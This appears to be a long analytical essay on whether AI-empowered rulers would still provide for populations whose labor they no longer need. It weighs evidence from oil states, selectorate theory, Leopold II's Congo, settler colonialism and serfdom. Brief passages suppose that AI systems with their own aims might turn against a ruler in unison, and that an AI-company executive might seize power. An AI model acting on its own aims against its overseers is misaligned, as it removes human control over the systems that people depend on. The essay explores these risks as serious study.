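Norway, Oman and Equatorial Guinea show how much the treatment of people can vary between states with a large income from oil.

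| | Norway | Oman | Equatorial Guinea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource wealth | National oil fund worth over $300,000 per person in 2025 | Just over $8,000 per person a year, 1995–2014 | Just over $8,000 per person a year, 1995–2014 |
| Early childhood deaths per 1,000 births | About 3 in 2010 | 159 in 1971, 9 in 2010 | 263 in 1971, 109 in 2010 |
| Political rights | Elected government, rated free by Freedom House | Hereditary sultan, rated not free | Same president since 1979, rated not free |

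Norway was a working democracy and fairly rich when it found oil, and wealth matters in Ross's model. In that model, a country of 20 million people that discovers an oil field worth $10 billion a year loses 0.93 points on his ten-point scale if its average income is $800, but only 0.16 if it is $8,000. Andersen and Ross also cite research finding that oil keeps autocracies from becoming democratic but on average has no effect on existing democracies.

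Norway shows that a country with strong institutions can receive a great deal of oil money without losing them. But its government still gets most of its revenue from other sources and needs its citizens to work, so we can't tell from Norway whether those institutions would survive if the government needed neither the other revenue nor its citizens' work.

Oman and Equatorial Guinea are a closer match. Both were desperately poor around 1970 and had the same kind of income, and one autocrat ruled each of them for decades. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog 2024) explains the difference by the threats their rulers faced. Sultan Qaboos of Oman took power in 1970, in the middle of a war against foreign-backed leftist rebels. Eibl and Hertog argue that such revolutionary movements frighten oil-rich rulers into spending on the whole population to win it over. They expect a small elite to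 keep most of the money when there is no such threat.

Eibl and Hertog tested this on oil-rich and oil-poor states around the world. One of their methods compares each threatened state with a combination of other states whose welfare had followed a similar path before the threat appeared. The later difference in welfare is an estimate of the threat's effect. This is stronger evidence than two matching cases, although a state that attracts revolutionaries may differ in other ways from one that doesn't.

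This explanation fits poorly with the security view, which holds that fear makes rulers cruel, because Qaboos seems to have funded clinics and schools for Omanis out of fear of revolution. Fear can have both effects, though, and Qaboos also fought the rebels. The effect also depends on whom the ruler fears, since a mass movement gives him a reason to please the public, but if he mainly fears his own officers, he has a reason to pay them.

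Oman's services kept improving long after the war ended in the 1970s. Qaboos may have cared about his people, or he may have expected trouble to return. When protests broke out in 2011, he promised 50,000 new jobs. It is hard to tell from this record what he would have done if no protest could have threatened him.

### Citizens and migrant workers in the Gulf

Gulf rulers also treat citizens and non-citizens very differently. In Qatar, non-citizens make up nearly nine-tenths of the population and do almost all the work in private companies. Citizens get free health care and education and can usually expect a well-paid government job.

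Migrants enter under a sponsorship system called *kafala*, which ties their right to stay to an employer. For years they needed that employer's permission to change jobs or leave the country. Qatar abolished most of these restrictions by 2020, but migrants still have little protection if they complain, and the government can deport them.

A ruler's need for people's labor protects them only if they can hurt the ruler by withholding it. Qatar treats migrants much worse than citizens, even though it relies more on migrants' labor. It needs a great many migrant workers but doesn't need any particular one, since it can easily replace a builder who goes on strike.

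It is harder to tell why Gulf rulers treat their citizens well. The good treatment clearly goes with citizenship rather than labor, so people whose work brings in little can still live very well. But rulers may feel loyal to citizens or want their approval. They may also fear them, since a government can't deport a discontented citizen as easily as a foreign worker. And generosity costs Qatar relatively little, because it has so few citizens for its gas and oil income.

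Citizens' consent evidently still matters to these governments. Several have introduced taxes and cut subsidies to reduce their deficits, and they have to consider how citizens will react. *Refinancing the Rentier State* (2021) reports two experiments in which Qataris chose between benefits, and their choices showed a clear and reliable order of priorities. Knowing that order would help a ruler who wants to make cuts without losing support, but a ruler who needed no support would want to know it only if he cared what people wanted.

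The Gulf example suggests that AI-empowered rulers might provide for people whose work has lost its value, but only if the rulers count them as their own. Those they leave out may get very little, however rich the country is. It also matters who decides who belongs, because Gulf rulers share family, tribal and historical ties with their citizens, while the board of an AI company might have no such ties to anyone it came to govern.

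### Governments that live on foreign aid

Aid can work like oil money because a government gets it without taxing its people. Faisal Ahmed, in *The Perils of Unearned Foreign Income* (2012), found that aid and the money migrants send home helped autocratic governments stay in office. Donors may prefer governments that already look stable, so to separate cause from effect, Ahmed used changes in the price of oil. When it rose, rich Muslim oil states gave more aid to poorer Muslim countries, whose own politics had not caused the rise. He argues that the recipient governments let this money pay for things people would otherwise expect from the state, and spent the savings on patronage.

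But a ruler who depends on aid still needs donors, who can attach conditions to their money or stop paying it. In November 1991 Kenya's donors suspended new aid, and within weeks President Daniel arap Moi legalized opposition parties. The donors got him to change the rules, but he kept power by winning the 1992 election against a divided opposition. In Jordan, a fall in aid and in money from workers abroad during the 1980s led to more pressure for political representation, according to research that Ross cites.

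Donors don't always use this power to benefit the recipient's people. Many have paid dictators for military bases or support against a rival. A ruler who lives on aid depends on foreigners instead of his citizens, and those foreigners may or may not care how he treats his people.

An AI-empowered ruler could be in the same position if a foreign company or government supplied the chips or ran the models. The supplier could then demand better treatment of the population, or something else. A ruler who controlled the whole supply himself would not face such demands.

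### How far this evidence carries over

Rulers who live on oil are only partly independent of other people, because they still need soldiers, oil workers and foreign buyers. The shah of Iran spent much of his oil income on the army, but strikes by oil workers in late 1978 cut off much of that income and helped to overthrow him. Kuwait's ruling family needed foreign armies to retake the country from Iraq in 1991.

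The effect on political rights probably also applies to rulers empowered by AI. Its likely cause is that the government no longer has to bargain with people for money, and AI would strengthen that cause by also removing the need to bargain for their labor and armed service. But the evidence comes from autocracies that stay autocratic, so it is weaker evidence on whether an established democracy would collapse.

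The evidence on welfare doesn't support a similar prediction. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had about the same level of resource income but differed enormously in welfare. If the threat of revolt explains the difference, a ruler empowered by AI might be generous during the transition and stop once his power was secure, whereas the generosity might continue if the explanation is Qaboos's own wishes. The ruler's background may also matter, because hereditary sultans expect their sons or other relatives to live among the same people, and a company executive who seized power might not.

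Economists and political scientists have also proposed explanations of democracy that don't depend mainly on taxes. von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, a review presented at the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, considers what automation would do to each of them:

- *Movable wealth.* Rich people find democracy less threatening when they can move their money abroad, because voters then can't tax them very heavily. Oil fields can't move. If wealth from AI turns out to be similarly fixed in place, or a few owners control most of it, the rich will have more reason to resist democracy.
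- *Mass armies.* Many European countries extended the vote around the time of major wars, when governments needed people to fight. A government with automated weapons would need fewer soldiers and would have less reason to offer them anything.
- *Educated workers.* Industrial economies needed skilled workers, who could bargain for more. Countries still compete for AI engineers, but that gives bargaining power to a small group, and automation may eventually take it away too.
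- *Information.* Democracies have often made better decisions because information moves more freely in them. Soviet planners couldn't process enough of it to run an economy from the center. AI might help future planners do so.

Von Knebel gives less weight to the theory that rulers share power because they fear an armed public. Libyans owned about 15 guns per 100 people in 2007 and still needed NATO air strikes to remove Muammar Gaddafi. But von Knebel notes that cheap autonomous weapons could spread to people outside government, which would give rulers a new reason to appease them.

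Nearly all these theories imply less democracy, but they aren't independent evidence, because they share the assumption that elites give people rights when doing so benefits the elites. Von Knebel also concentrates on transitions that rulers started or assisted rather than on revolutions, and this focus makes rulers' calculations look especially important. The theories explain why people got the vote, not whether they had enough to eat or could see a doctor.

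Von Knebel suggests that autocracies like those in the Gulf might turn out to be the most stable, because elites would still provide basic services to secure their power and would gain popular support in return. This is plausible only as long as the elites can still lose power.

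## What coalition theory predicts when the supporters are machines

Oil money frees a ruler from taxpayers, but he still needs the officers, ministers and relatives who keep him in office. *Selectorate theory* holds that how a ruler treats his people depends on how many such supporters he needs. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) sets out a mathematical version of the theory, and their book *The Logic of Political Survival* followed in 2003.

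Coalition theory assumes that leaders want to stay in office, because they need office to do anything else they want. The *selectorate* is everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader, and the *winning coalition* is the members of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In a mass democracy, the selectorate is the electorate. In a one-party state, it may be the party members senior enough to install or remove a leader, and the winning coalition may be a handful of them.

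The leader receives revenue each year. She can spend it on *public goods*, such as courts and national defense, which benefit everyone, or on *private goods*, such as bribes and monopolies, which go only to her coalition. She keeps whatever is left. A challenger makes his own offer, and he takes over if he wins away enough of her supporters and puts together a coalition of his own.

### Why a small coalition is cheap

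In an example from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a leader has $1,000, which would buy a public good worth $20 to every person in the country. If she needs 10 supporters, she can pay them $100 each instead, and they will prefer the cash. If she needs 100, she can pay them only $10 each, and they will prefer the public good. A leader with a large coalition therefore provides public goods to please her supporters, and everyone else benefits too.

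How much she has to spend depends on how easily the challenger can tempt her supporters away. He can promise them the whole $1,000 for the year in which they help him take over, but he can't credibly promise to keep them afterwards, because once in office he will prefer the people he gets on with best. So a supporter who defects has only a *W*/*S* chance of a lasting place in his coalition, where *W* is the size of the coalition and *S* the size of the selectorate.

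Suppose the selectorate has 1,000 members, who value a dollar next year at 90 cents today and each extra dollar as much as the last. With a coalition of 10, the leader needs to pay each supporter about $10.09 a year. That income is worth $100.90 in total to a supporter who stays loyal. A defector would get $100 at once and then a one-in-a-hundred chance of $10.09 a year, which is worth about 90 cents. The two options are worth the same, so her supporters stay, and she keeps $899.

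With a coalition of 100, the ruler rewards her supporters with public goods, which they would still enjoy if they defected to the challenger. They have nothing to lose by leaving, so she has to match the challenger's offer in full.

| Coalition | Selectorate | Leader spends | Leader keeps | Everyone else gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | $101 | $899 | Nothing |
| 10 | 20 | $182 | $818 | Nothing |
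| 100 | 1,000 | $1,000 | $0 | A public good worth $20 each |

In the middle row, supporters are harder to replace. Leaders have only 20 people to choose from, so a defector has an even chance of a place in the new leader's coalition, and loyalty costs nearly twice as much. The full model gives less extreme results, because people value each additional dollar less and leaders provide both kinds of goods.

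### When the coalition shrinks to nothing

For a coalition small enough to prefer cash, the leader's spending in this example is

*R*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *dW*/*S*),

where *R* is her revenue and *d* is today's value of a dollar next year, here 0.9. As *W* gets smaller, her spending falls toward a tenth of her revenue but no further. Even a leader with a single supporter has to pay that person about $100, because a challenger could offer him the whole $1,000. A leader with no supporters at all has nobody for a challenger to bribe, and she keeps everything.

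That last step lets her keep only another tenth of her revenue, but it also removes the threat of losing office, from which all the theory's predictions derive. *Selectorate Theory*, an entry on the AI safety site Alignment Forum, gives the theory's premise as "no leader can rule alone". An AI-empowered ruler might be able to, and then we could use the theory to work out how much the ruler is free to spend, but not what the ruler would spend it on.

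Coalition theory gives specific reasons for how the worst small-coalition regimes, such as North Korea, treat the public. Their rulers neglect the public partly because money spent on clinics at the generals' expense could lose them the generals' support. They restrict the press and public meetings because these help opponents organize. They also provide some schooling and health care because they need people who can work. None of these reasons would apply to a ruler who needed no one, so it doesn't follow that he would be like these rulers but slightly worse. He could build hospitals without upsetting any generals, or close them without losing any revenue.

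The public would lose one more protection if the supporters were machines. In the theory, people outside the coalition benefit from public goods because the leader's supporters want the same goods. Generals want clean air, for example, and everyone else breathes the same air. Machines need electricity, cooling and spare parts, and supplying these does little for the public. It might even leave people with less electricity and land.

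The dependence view and the security view are both compatible with all this, but they differ on how a ruler would use money he no longer has to spend on staying in power. Bueno de Mesquita (2007), in *Leopold II and the Selectorate*, says that autocrats can steal such money or do good works with it. He counts Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore and Deng Xiaoping of China among the civic-minded ones. He thinks Mao Zedong and Fidel Castro really wanted to help the poor but had bad ideas about how to do it. He judges most autocrats to be more like Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines or Mobutu Sese Seko of Zaire, who looted their countries.

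A pessimist can treat this list as a forecast. Herd could reply that good advice from AI would have prevented Mao's mistakes, and that a ruler who has everything gains little by looting. The list supports the pessimist's view, since these rulers could spend the money as they liked and mostly kept it for themselves. But they may have had a practical reason to hoard it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggest that leaders can hold unspent revenue in reserve to buy loyalty in a crisis. A ruler whom nobody could remove wouldn't need that reserve, so the looting is weaker evidence of pure greed than it seems.

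### Leopold II in Belgium and the Congo

Leopold II became king of Belgium in 1865 and personally owned the Congo Free State from 1885 to 1908. Bueno de Mesquita considers this a nearly perfect natural experiment, because the same man ruled two countries at once and needed very different numbers of supporters in each.

In Belgium he had to work with ministers and an elected parliament. Only 137,000 of nearly six million Belgians could vote when his reign began, though this franchise was fairly democratic for the time. He backed a large program of public works to reduce unemployment. He also supported an 1889 law that banned the employment of children under twelve and limited older children to twelve hours of work a day.

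Leopold never visited the Congo, and to control it he needed only a hired force, the Force Publique. He set quotas for rubber and paid the force low wages plus commissions on what it delivered. Its men tortured, maimed and killed people who failed to meet their quotas, and cut off hands as proof of how many supposed rebels they had killed. As many as ten million people may have died. Leopold gave up the Congo only when the evidence of atrocities had become undeniable and the Belgian parliament and foreign opinion forced him to.

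Bueno de Mesquita argues that the real Leopold was the one in the Congo, where he could choose how to govern. To show that racism can't be the main explanation for Leopold's conduct there, he compares him with Mobutu, who was Congolese and ruled the same country for 32 years from 1965. Mobutu also relied on a small coalition. He stole a great deal of foreign aid and, by Bueno de Mesquita's account, was responsible for hundreds of thousands of murders.

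The profits from rubber are a rival explanation for why Leopold ruled the Congo more brutally than Belgium. The two countries differed in more than the size of his coalition. World demand for rubber was growing, and collecting it was slow, tedious work, so Leopold could get rich by forcing people to do it. Belgium's wealth came from coal, industry and trade, where terror would have brought him much less. Companies in the neighboring French Congo also used violence to make people collect rubber, although France had an elected government. A defender of the theory could answer that the Africans in that colony had no say in choosing the government.

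The comparison with Mobutu doesn't rule out this explanation, because he too controlled a country rich in natural resources. If anything, the difference between the two men supports it. Both had small coalitions, but Mobutu could rely on copper and foreign aid, which didn't require him to force millions of people into the forest, and he killed far fewer. Both explanations can be true. Rubber gave Leopold a reason to use violence, and nobody who suffered from it had the power to stop him.

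The Belgian half of the comparison has a weakness too. Leopold inherited his throne, so voters could not remove him, and it isn't obvious who belonged to his winning coalition. Belgium's reforms may be better evidence about its parliament than about his incentives. According to a review from the Independent Institute, the 2003 book sometimes seems to fit historical events to the model after the fact, and the same worry applies here.

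If Leopold was cruel because he didn't need the support of the Congolese, a ruler who can use AI to do without anyone's support is frightening. If he was cruel because he needed their labor, machines that did the work would remove the motive. On either explanation, his conduct in Belgium was a poor guide to what he would do in the Congo. Similarly, the good record of a president or chief executive who has always had to obey the law is weak evidence of how that person would rule if they no longer had to.

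### What the statistics show

The 2003 book tested the theory on data from many countries and reported that those with larger coalitions had faster growth, better education and longer lives. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, found a serious mistake in these tests. Countries with large coalitions are mostly democracies, so a fair test has to separate the effect of coalition size from the effects of democracy's other features. The book's method attributed the effects that coalition size and democracy shared to coalition size alone, which amounts to not controlling for democracy at all.

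When Clarke and Stone corrected this, 33 of 70 results lost statistical significance or reversed. According to the book, people in countries with the largest coalitions lived nearly 13.5 years longer than those in countries with the smallest. Clarke and Stone found this estimate more than four times too large. When they used a different measure of coalition size relative to the selectorate, 2 results supported the theory, 10 contradicted it and 17 showed no clear effect.

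In *Retesting Selectorate Theory*, Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2008) accepted their critics' objection to their method but not the critics' conclusion. In new tests, coalition size had the predicted effect on 28 of 31 public and private goods. But the measures are still crude. The book's measure of coalition size has only five possible values and comes largely from the same ratings political scientists use to measure democracy, so it is hard to tell whether governments serve people better because they need many supporters or because of something else about democracy, such as a free press. This uncertainty matters less for AI-empowered rulers than for democracies, because a ruler who needed nobody could abolish the free press too.

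The differences between autocracies are more relevant here, and the theory explains them less well. Gallagher and Hanson (2013), in *Authoritarian Survival, Resilience, and the Selectorate Theory*, point out that the theory predicts that communist states will all resemble North Korea. Yet China and Vietnam grew quickly and greatly reduced poverty while a narrow elite kept control. South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore had also developed rapidly under small ruling groups.

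Gallagher and Hanson see two faults in the model. It assumes that all supporters want the same things, so only their number matters, but a small group may favor policies that help the whole country. It also groups roads and schools with free speech, so it cannot account for a government that provides the first two but suppresses speech. Their later article, *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* (2015), adds that many autocracies have no effective rules for who chooses the next ruler, which makes the selectorate and the winning coalition hard to identify, and it calls the theory "a blunt instrument" for understanding such regimes.

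*Political Favoritism and Regime Stability* (2022), a Growth Lab talk at Harvard, presents newer results from two of the researchers who developed the theory. They found that coalition size has no significant effect on a country's average growth, but that growth varies much more under small coalitions, especially when one leader replaces another. The values view would predict this, since who rules matters more when fewer people can hold the ruler back. But growth is only a rough guide to how rulers treat people, and small-coalition countries may have less stable economies for other reasons, such as reliance on a single export.

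They also found that the longer a leader has been in office, the fewer public goods the government provides and the more it tortures. They think this is because leaders gradually weed out unreliable supporters, and those who remain are cheaper to keep. This counts against the security view, according to which rulers become kinder as they become safer. But the speakers described these tests as quick and simple, and long-serving autocrats still have something to fear. Supporters start looking for a replacement when they learn that a ruler is dying, and Bueno de Mesquita thinks this helped bring down both Leopold and Mobutu. So the finding covers rulers who had become safer, but none whose power was secure.

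### Who would still be essential

A ruler with loyal machines could still need a few people, most obviously the engineers who maintain the AI systems. If he needs ten engineers and a thousand are qualified, the ten are like the supporters in the table's first row, and he can buy their loyalty cheaply. If only twenty are qualified, he has to pay the ten more. The rest of the population gets nothing in either case, because the ten would rather he paid them than spent the money on everyone.

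That changes if the engineers care about more than money, as Gallagher and Hanson's criticism suggests they might. Ten people who refused to work for a murderous ruler could protect millions. But the ruler would prefer engineers without such scruples, and would have good reason to replace even those with AI, since the theory holds that leaders want the smallest coalition they can get. In *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith extend the theory to rulers who face a revolution, and find that whether they suppress or appease opponents depends partly on where the government gets its money. Rulers whose income doesn't come from taxing people's work are especially likely to shrink their coalitions when threatened. Income from AI could have the same effect during the transition.

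Companies that supply chips don't fit easily into the model. They have no say in choosing the ruler and no challenger to put in his place, but they can refuse to sell to him. The chips he already had would keep working, so a refusal would hurt him slowly, as hardware wore out and rivals bought better equipment.

AI systems could also be essential supporters. A system that reliably obeys the ruler can't defect to a challenger who offers more, so the money spent running it doesn't buy loyalty. But if the systems have aims of their own, the ruler depends on them much as a dictator depends on his army. Thousands of copies of one model might all turn against him at once, which would make them more like a single supporter than a large coalition. Coalition theory can't predict what would keep them loyal, because it assumes that supporters want money and public services.

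A human rival might also steal control of the machines, and he wouldn't need popular support to do it. This threat would give the ruler good reason to be afraid, but treating people well wouldn't make him any safer, so he would do better to spend money on computer security.

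## Populations whose labor was not wanted

Most people have mattered to their rulers as workers and taxpayers, not as members of a winning coalition. Some governments have had little use even for the work of certain peoples they ruled. The history of those peoples is the closest thing to a test of what happens when a whole population becomes useless to its rulers.

### Colonies that wanted workers and colonies that wanted land

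The historian Patrick Wolfe classified colonies by what the colonizers wanted. In an extractive, or "franchise", colony, a few officials and traders lived off the work of a large local population, as the British did in India. In a settler colony, the newcomers came to stay and wanted the land. Wolfe (2006), in *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native*, argued that settlers therefore try to eliminate the people already living there. He distinguished elimination from genocide, because settlers can also drive people away, raise their children as settlers or stop recognizing them as Indigenous.

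Wolfe illustrates the difference by comparing enslaved black people with Native Americans in the United States. Every child born to an enslaved woman made a slaveholder richer, and American law came to count people with any known African ancestry as black. A Native American child, however, was one more person with a claim to land, and officials often required a minimum share of Native ancestry to count someone as Native. In *What is Settler Colonialism?*, Wolfe told the Pinky Show that slaveholders went to great lengths to keep slaves alive, while settlers valued Indigenous people only for the land they could take from them.

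Many historians find the division too neat. *Reflections on the Anthropology of Sovereignty and Settler Colonialism* points out that settlers sometimes used Indigenous people as workers while taking their land, as in California and Queensland.

### California and Queensland

American forces occupied California in 1846, and the gold rush began two years later. Madley writes in *An American Genocide* (2016) that the Native population fell from perhaps 150,000 in 1846 to 30,000 in 1873. He told Karlin in *The Hidden History of How California Was Built on Genocide* that vigilantes, militiamen and soldiers killed at least 9,492 to 16,094 Native people, and probably many more.

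The killings in that range equal 8–13% of the fall in population. Disease, starvation, exposure and a collapse in births account for most of the rest, but nobody kept the records needed to separate them. Settlers were partly responsible for these losses too. Attackers destroyed villages and food stores and drove people into deserts and mountains, where hunger made infections more deadly. At the Round Valley Reservation, officials expected Native workers to live on 480 to 910 calories a day, and later on 160 to 390, according to USC Dornsife's *Benjamin Madley presents on the genocide of California Indians*. The reservations had hundreds of cattle, but the workers weren't allowed to eat the meat.

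Some Californians wanted Native labor, and slave raiders and officials took at least 3,000 to 4,000 Native children from their people. But the gold rush brought in so many other workers that the state's economy didn't depend on Native ones.

Under Spanish and Mexican rule, when missions and ranches relied heavily on forced Native labor, the Native population had fallen more slowly. Historians usually estimate that it fell from about 310,000 in 1769 to 150,000 in 1846, or roughly 1% a year, compared with 6% a year between 1846 and 1873. The need for Native labor did not stop the decline, and the missions were deadly. The comparison is also loose, because the Spanish and Mexicans controlled mainly the coast and were far fewer than the Americans who came later.

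Madley holds California's elected officials chiefly responsible for the killing. Governors called out or authorized at least 24 militia expeditions between 1850 and 1861, which killed at least 1,342 people, and legislators raised up to $1.51 million to pay for them. Federal negotiators signed 18 treaties that would have reserved about 7.5 million acres for Native peoples, but the Senate rejected all of them in 1852, after Californian politicians objected to giving up land that could be farmed or mined. These politicians had a large winning coalition, but that did not protect Native people, who had no vote and lived on land the voters wanted.

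Settlers in Queensland, in northeastern Australia, wanted pasture for sheep and cattle. The colony's government ran the Native Police, a force of Aboriginal troopers under white officers. According to Queensland State Archives' *Queensland Frontier Wars*, the force's sole purpose was to use violence to eliminate resistance to settlement. The Australian broadcaster SBS reports that the Aboriginal population fell by almost 90% between 1830 and 1890, to no more than 25,000.

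Estimating how many of these people settlers and police killed is much harder. One conservative estimate was that the Native Police killed 24,000 or more, and that police and private settlers together killed about twice that number. In *'I Cannot Say the Numbers that Were Killed'*, Evans and Ørsted–Jensen (2014) made a new estimate of police killings from the number of camps, how long each one lasted, how often patrols went out and surviving records of clashes. Including killings by settlers, they estimated about 65,180 Aboriginal deaths between the 1820s and the 1900s, according to Triple A's *Raymond Evans and Robert Orsted Jensen*. Evans puts the ratio of Aboriginal to settler deaths at 44 to 1, as Monash Lens reports in *The ‘frontier wars’*.

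Mark Finnane and Jonathan Richards consider such high estimates unreliable. They find errors in counting and calculation and say that the new studies underestimate selection bias, according to the Harry Gentle Resource Centre's summary of their article, *Speculating about genocide*. For instance, if patrols that killed people left more records than quiet ones, multiplying the average deaths per recorded patrol by the number of all patrols would give far too high a total.

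If the SBS population figures are right, the estimated killings equal between a fifth and three-tenths of the fall in population. The share is smaller if Finnane and Richards are right. Disease, hunger and displacement account for the rest, again in unknown proportions.

Many station owners in Queensland were short of stockmen once they had secured the land, and they employed Aboriginal survivors, often for little more than food and clothing. Killing then became less common. The need for workers may have contributed, but the settlers had also won by then and had less reason to kill.

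### Why landowners forced people to work

The economist Evsey Domar tried to explain why some societies force people to work and others don't. In *The Causes of Slavery* (1969), he argued that a country can have any two of free land, free peasants, and landowners who don't work, but never all three.

Suppose a family can grow 100 sacks of grain a year on free land and needs 40 to live. A landowner must offer the family 100 sacks to hire it, which is everything it would produce for him, so he makes no profit. If the government forbids peasants to leave, he can give the family 40 sacks and keep 60. The value of the family's labor gives him a reason to take away its freedom.

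If the population grows until all the good land is in use, and one more family adds only 40 sacks to the harvest, a free worker costs no more than a serf and is less trouble. Landowners then gain nothing by owning people and can live off rent. In Domar's account, the peasants become free, provided they stay poor. Something similar happened in Russia's Baltic provinces between 1816 and 1819, when landlords freed their serfs but kept the land, and most of the former serfs had to keep working for them.

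If an AI-powered machine could do the family's work for the equivalent of 5 sacks, Domar's reasoning implies that no landowner would enslave the family for its labor or pay it the 40 sacks it needs. People in that position would need land of their own or someone willing to support them.

Domar mentions sheep farming, a technology that reduced the need for labor. Sheep need a lot of land and few people, and in 16th-century England landowners turned cropland over to sheep and evicted many villagers. But they did not hunt the villagers down, as settlers hunted Native people in California. One reason may be that the Crown still needed people. Parliament passed laws against depopulation from 1489 onward, partly because empty villages couldn't supply soldiers. A ruler with a machine army wouldn't need villagers as soldiers.

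Domar admits that free land leads to serfdom only if the government is also willing to bind the peasants. The American North had plenty of land and mostly free farmers. He also can't explain why serfdom declined in England after the Black Death, even though labor became very scarce.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, built a model that can explain both outcomes:

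1. An employer first pays for means of coercion, which the model calls guns. They include guards, confiscated identity papers and friendly courts.
2. He then offers the worker a contract, with pay for good results and possibly punishment for bad ones.
3. A worker who refuses gets *u* − *g*, where *u* is the value of the best alternative and *g* is the harm the employer can do before the worker escapes.

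If a worker's alternative is worth 10 and the employer can do 7 worth of harm to a worker who refuses, the worker will accept a job worth only 3. Employers use more coercion when the worker's output is more valuable, and less when workers have better alternatives. Scarce labor therefore makes coercing serfs more profitable by raising the price of what they produce, but it can also make coercion less profitable by raising wages in the towns.

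Klein and Ogilvie (2017), in *Was Domar Right?*, tested Domar's theory on 11,349 villages in Bohemia, now part of the Czech Republic, using a 1757 tax register. The villages had the same crown and laws, so differences in national politics can't explain the results. As Domar would predict, serfs owed more forced labor where there was more land per worker, but the effect was moderate and weakened where labor was scarcest. They also found evidence that serfdom was strong in Bohemia partly because the towns were too weak to offer serfs a better life.

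In this model, more useful workers are worse off, because a more productive employer coerces his workers more. This contradicts a simple version of the dependence view, which holds that rulers treat people better the more they need them. A worker whose output is worth nothing faces no coercion and gets the full value of *u*, but *u* may be close to zero too if machines do all the work. The model also covers only force used to make people work, not force used to take land, as in the armed clearing of California.

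### How well Herd's account of Russian serfdom holds up

Herd took his account of late Russian serfdom from two AI models, but historians support its main claim, that the nobles' motives were mostly practical. According to Domar, who relies largely on the Russian historian Vasily Kliuchevsky, serfdom began as a way to pay for an army. Moscow fought long wars from the late 15th century onward and couldn't support its soldiers from taxes, so it gave them land instead. But the conquest of the Volga region, which began in 1552, opened up better soil, and many peasants moved there, leaving the soldiers with too few people to work their estates. Under pressure from these landholders, the government gradually stopped peasants from moving, and by the middle of the 17th century most were serfs.

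Money still mattered two centuries later. By the late 1850s nobles had mortgaged about two-thirds of their serfs to state lenders, so some plausibly demanded more from their serfs to avoid ruin. But because so many nobles were in debt, debt alone can't explain why a few were much crueler than the rest. Herd also says that Russian nobles put less effort into justifying serfdom than American slaveholders did into justifying slavery. Domar likewise thought the Americans defended their system much more zealously.

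The claim that sadism was rare is harder to confirm. In 1768 a Russian court convicted the noblewoman Darya Saltykova of killing 38 serfs, most of them women and girls. She was rich, so need doesn't explain the killings. She escaped punishment for years although serfs complained repeatedly. A decree of 1767 made it a crime for serfs to petition the ruler against their masters. We know about Saltykova because the state eventually investigated her, and it is unclear how many similar cases the state missed.

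In *Serfdom and Social Control in Russia* (1986), a study of one large estate, the historian Steven Hoch found that the serfs ate fairly well by European standards but that managers flogged them routinely. The floggings kept people working, which fits Herd's idea of instrumental cruelty. A ruler with machines wouldn't need to flog anyone to get work done. But such estates show how much pain owners will inflict for a modest gain.

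### When being needed kept people alive

Domar notes that Russian serfs had enough to live on and even multiplied while spending half their time or more working for someone else. The enslaved population of the United States also grew. Traders brought about 400,000 Africans to what became the United States, where nearly four million people were enslaved by 1860. By contrast, the Indigenous populations of California and Queensland fell by 80% or more within a lifetime.

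The British Caribbean is an exception to the pattern of rulers keeping alive the people whose labor they wanted. Traders brought more than two million Africans there, yet fewer than 800,000 enslaved people were alive when Parliament ended slavery in 1834. Sugar work was exceptionally hard, disease was worse, and for a long time buying a new worker was cheaper for planters than raising a child. Many planters started taking more trouble to keep mothers and infants alive only after Britain banned the slave trade in 1807. Leopold's Congo is another exception, since its rulers badly wanted labor and millions still died.

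Rulers' need for labor has protected people's lives more reliably than their freedom, and mainly where workers were expensive to replace. Rulers empowered by AI could replace any worker cheaply, which would remove both this protection and the reason to enslave people.

### Peoples who were useless but in nobody's way

Settlers in California and Queensland did not need the labor of the people who lived there, and they wanted those people's land, so these cases do not show the effect of unneeded labor on its own. Herd makes the same point about cousin_it's example of Native Americans. To separate the two causes, we need cases of peoples whose labor nobody needed and who had nothing that anyone powerful wanted.

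The Sentinelese, who live on a small forested island in the Andamans, in the Bay of Bengal, come close to being a population whose labor the state does not want. They number perhaps 50 to 200, contribute nothing to India's economy, and attack most people who land on their island. Indian officials used to bring them gifts but stopped visiting regularly in the 1990s, and the government now forbids anyone to go near. When the islanders killed an American missionary in 2018, India neither punished them nor recovered his body.

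The Great Andamanese, on the larger islands nearby, were no more useful to outsiders, but the British wanted their harbor for a prison colony, which they founded in 1858. There were several thousand Great Andamanese at the time and only about 20 a century later. Most died of diseases carried by the settlers and convicts who arrived when the British took the land, so the population collapsed without the British needing to want them dead.

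India protects the Shompen, a people of a few hundred on the island of Great Nicobar, under the same 1956 regulation as the Sentinelese. Most Shompen avoid outsiders, and for decades the government largely left them alone. But Great Nicobar lies close to one of the world's busiest shipping routes, and in 2022 India approved a container port, an airport and a new town there. The government says the project will not displace the Shompen, but critics fear that disease and the loss of forest will destroy them anyway.

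The Panará lived deep in the Brazilian Amazon, and outsiders had little use for them. In the early 1970s, the military government built a highway through their land. Officials made peaceful contact in 1973, and within two years infections had reduced their number from several hundred to 79.

Since 1987 Brazil's policy has been to leave isolated peoples alone unless they are in danger. In one case, officials protected about 8,000 hectares of forest in the state of Rondônia around a single man until his death in 2022. He was the last survivor of a group that gunmen working for ranchers had probably killed. He could do nothing for the government, and ranchers wanted the land. This is evidence that a state can give up something of value to protect people who are of no use to it, as Herd would expect, though Brazil's officials also had to answer to courts, voters and campaigners.

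Protection has been weaker where the resource was worth more. In the late 1980s, tens of thousands of gold miners entered the land of the Yanomami, a much larger people with some outside contact. The miners brought malaria and polluted the rivers with mercury, and some murdered villagers. Brazil expelled most of the miners and recognized the territory in 1992. Miners returned in large numbers when the gold price rose and enforcement weakened, and in 2023 the government declared a health emergency. The miners were breaking the law, and a ruler with loyal machines could easily keep such people out if he wanted to, so this failure need not recur under him.

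In these cases, outsiders neglected peoples whose labor they didn't want, and did the worst harm when they wanted land, a harbor, a road or gold. This is evidence against the idea that rulers destroy people simply because they don't need them. But the cases are few and biased, because peoples left undisturbed often lived in places too remote to be worth the trouble.

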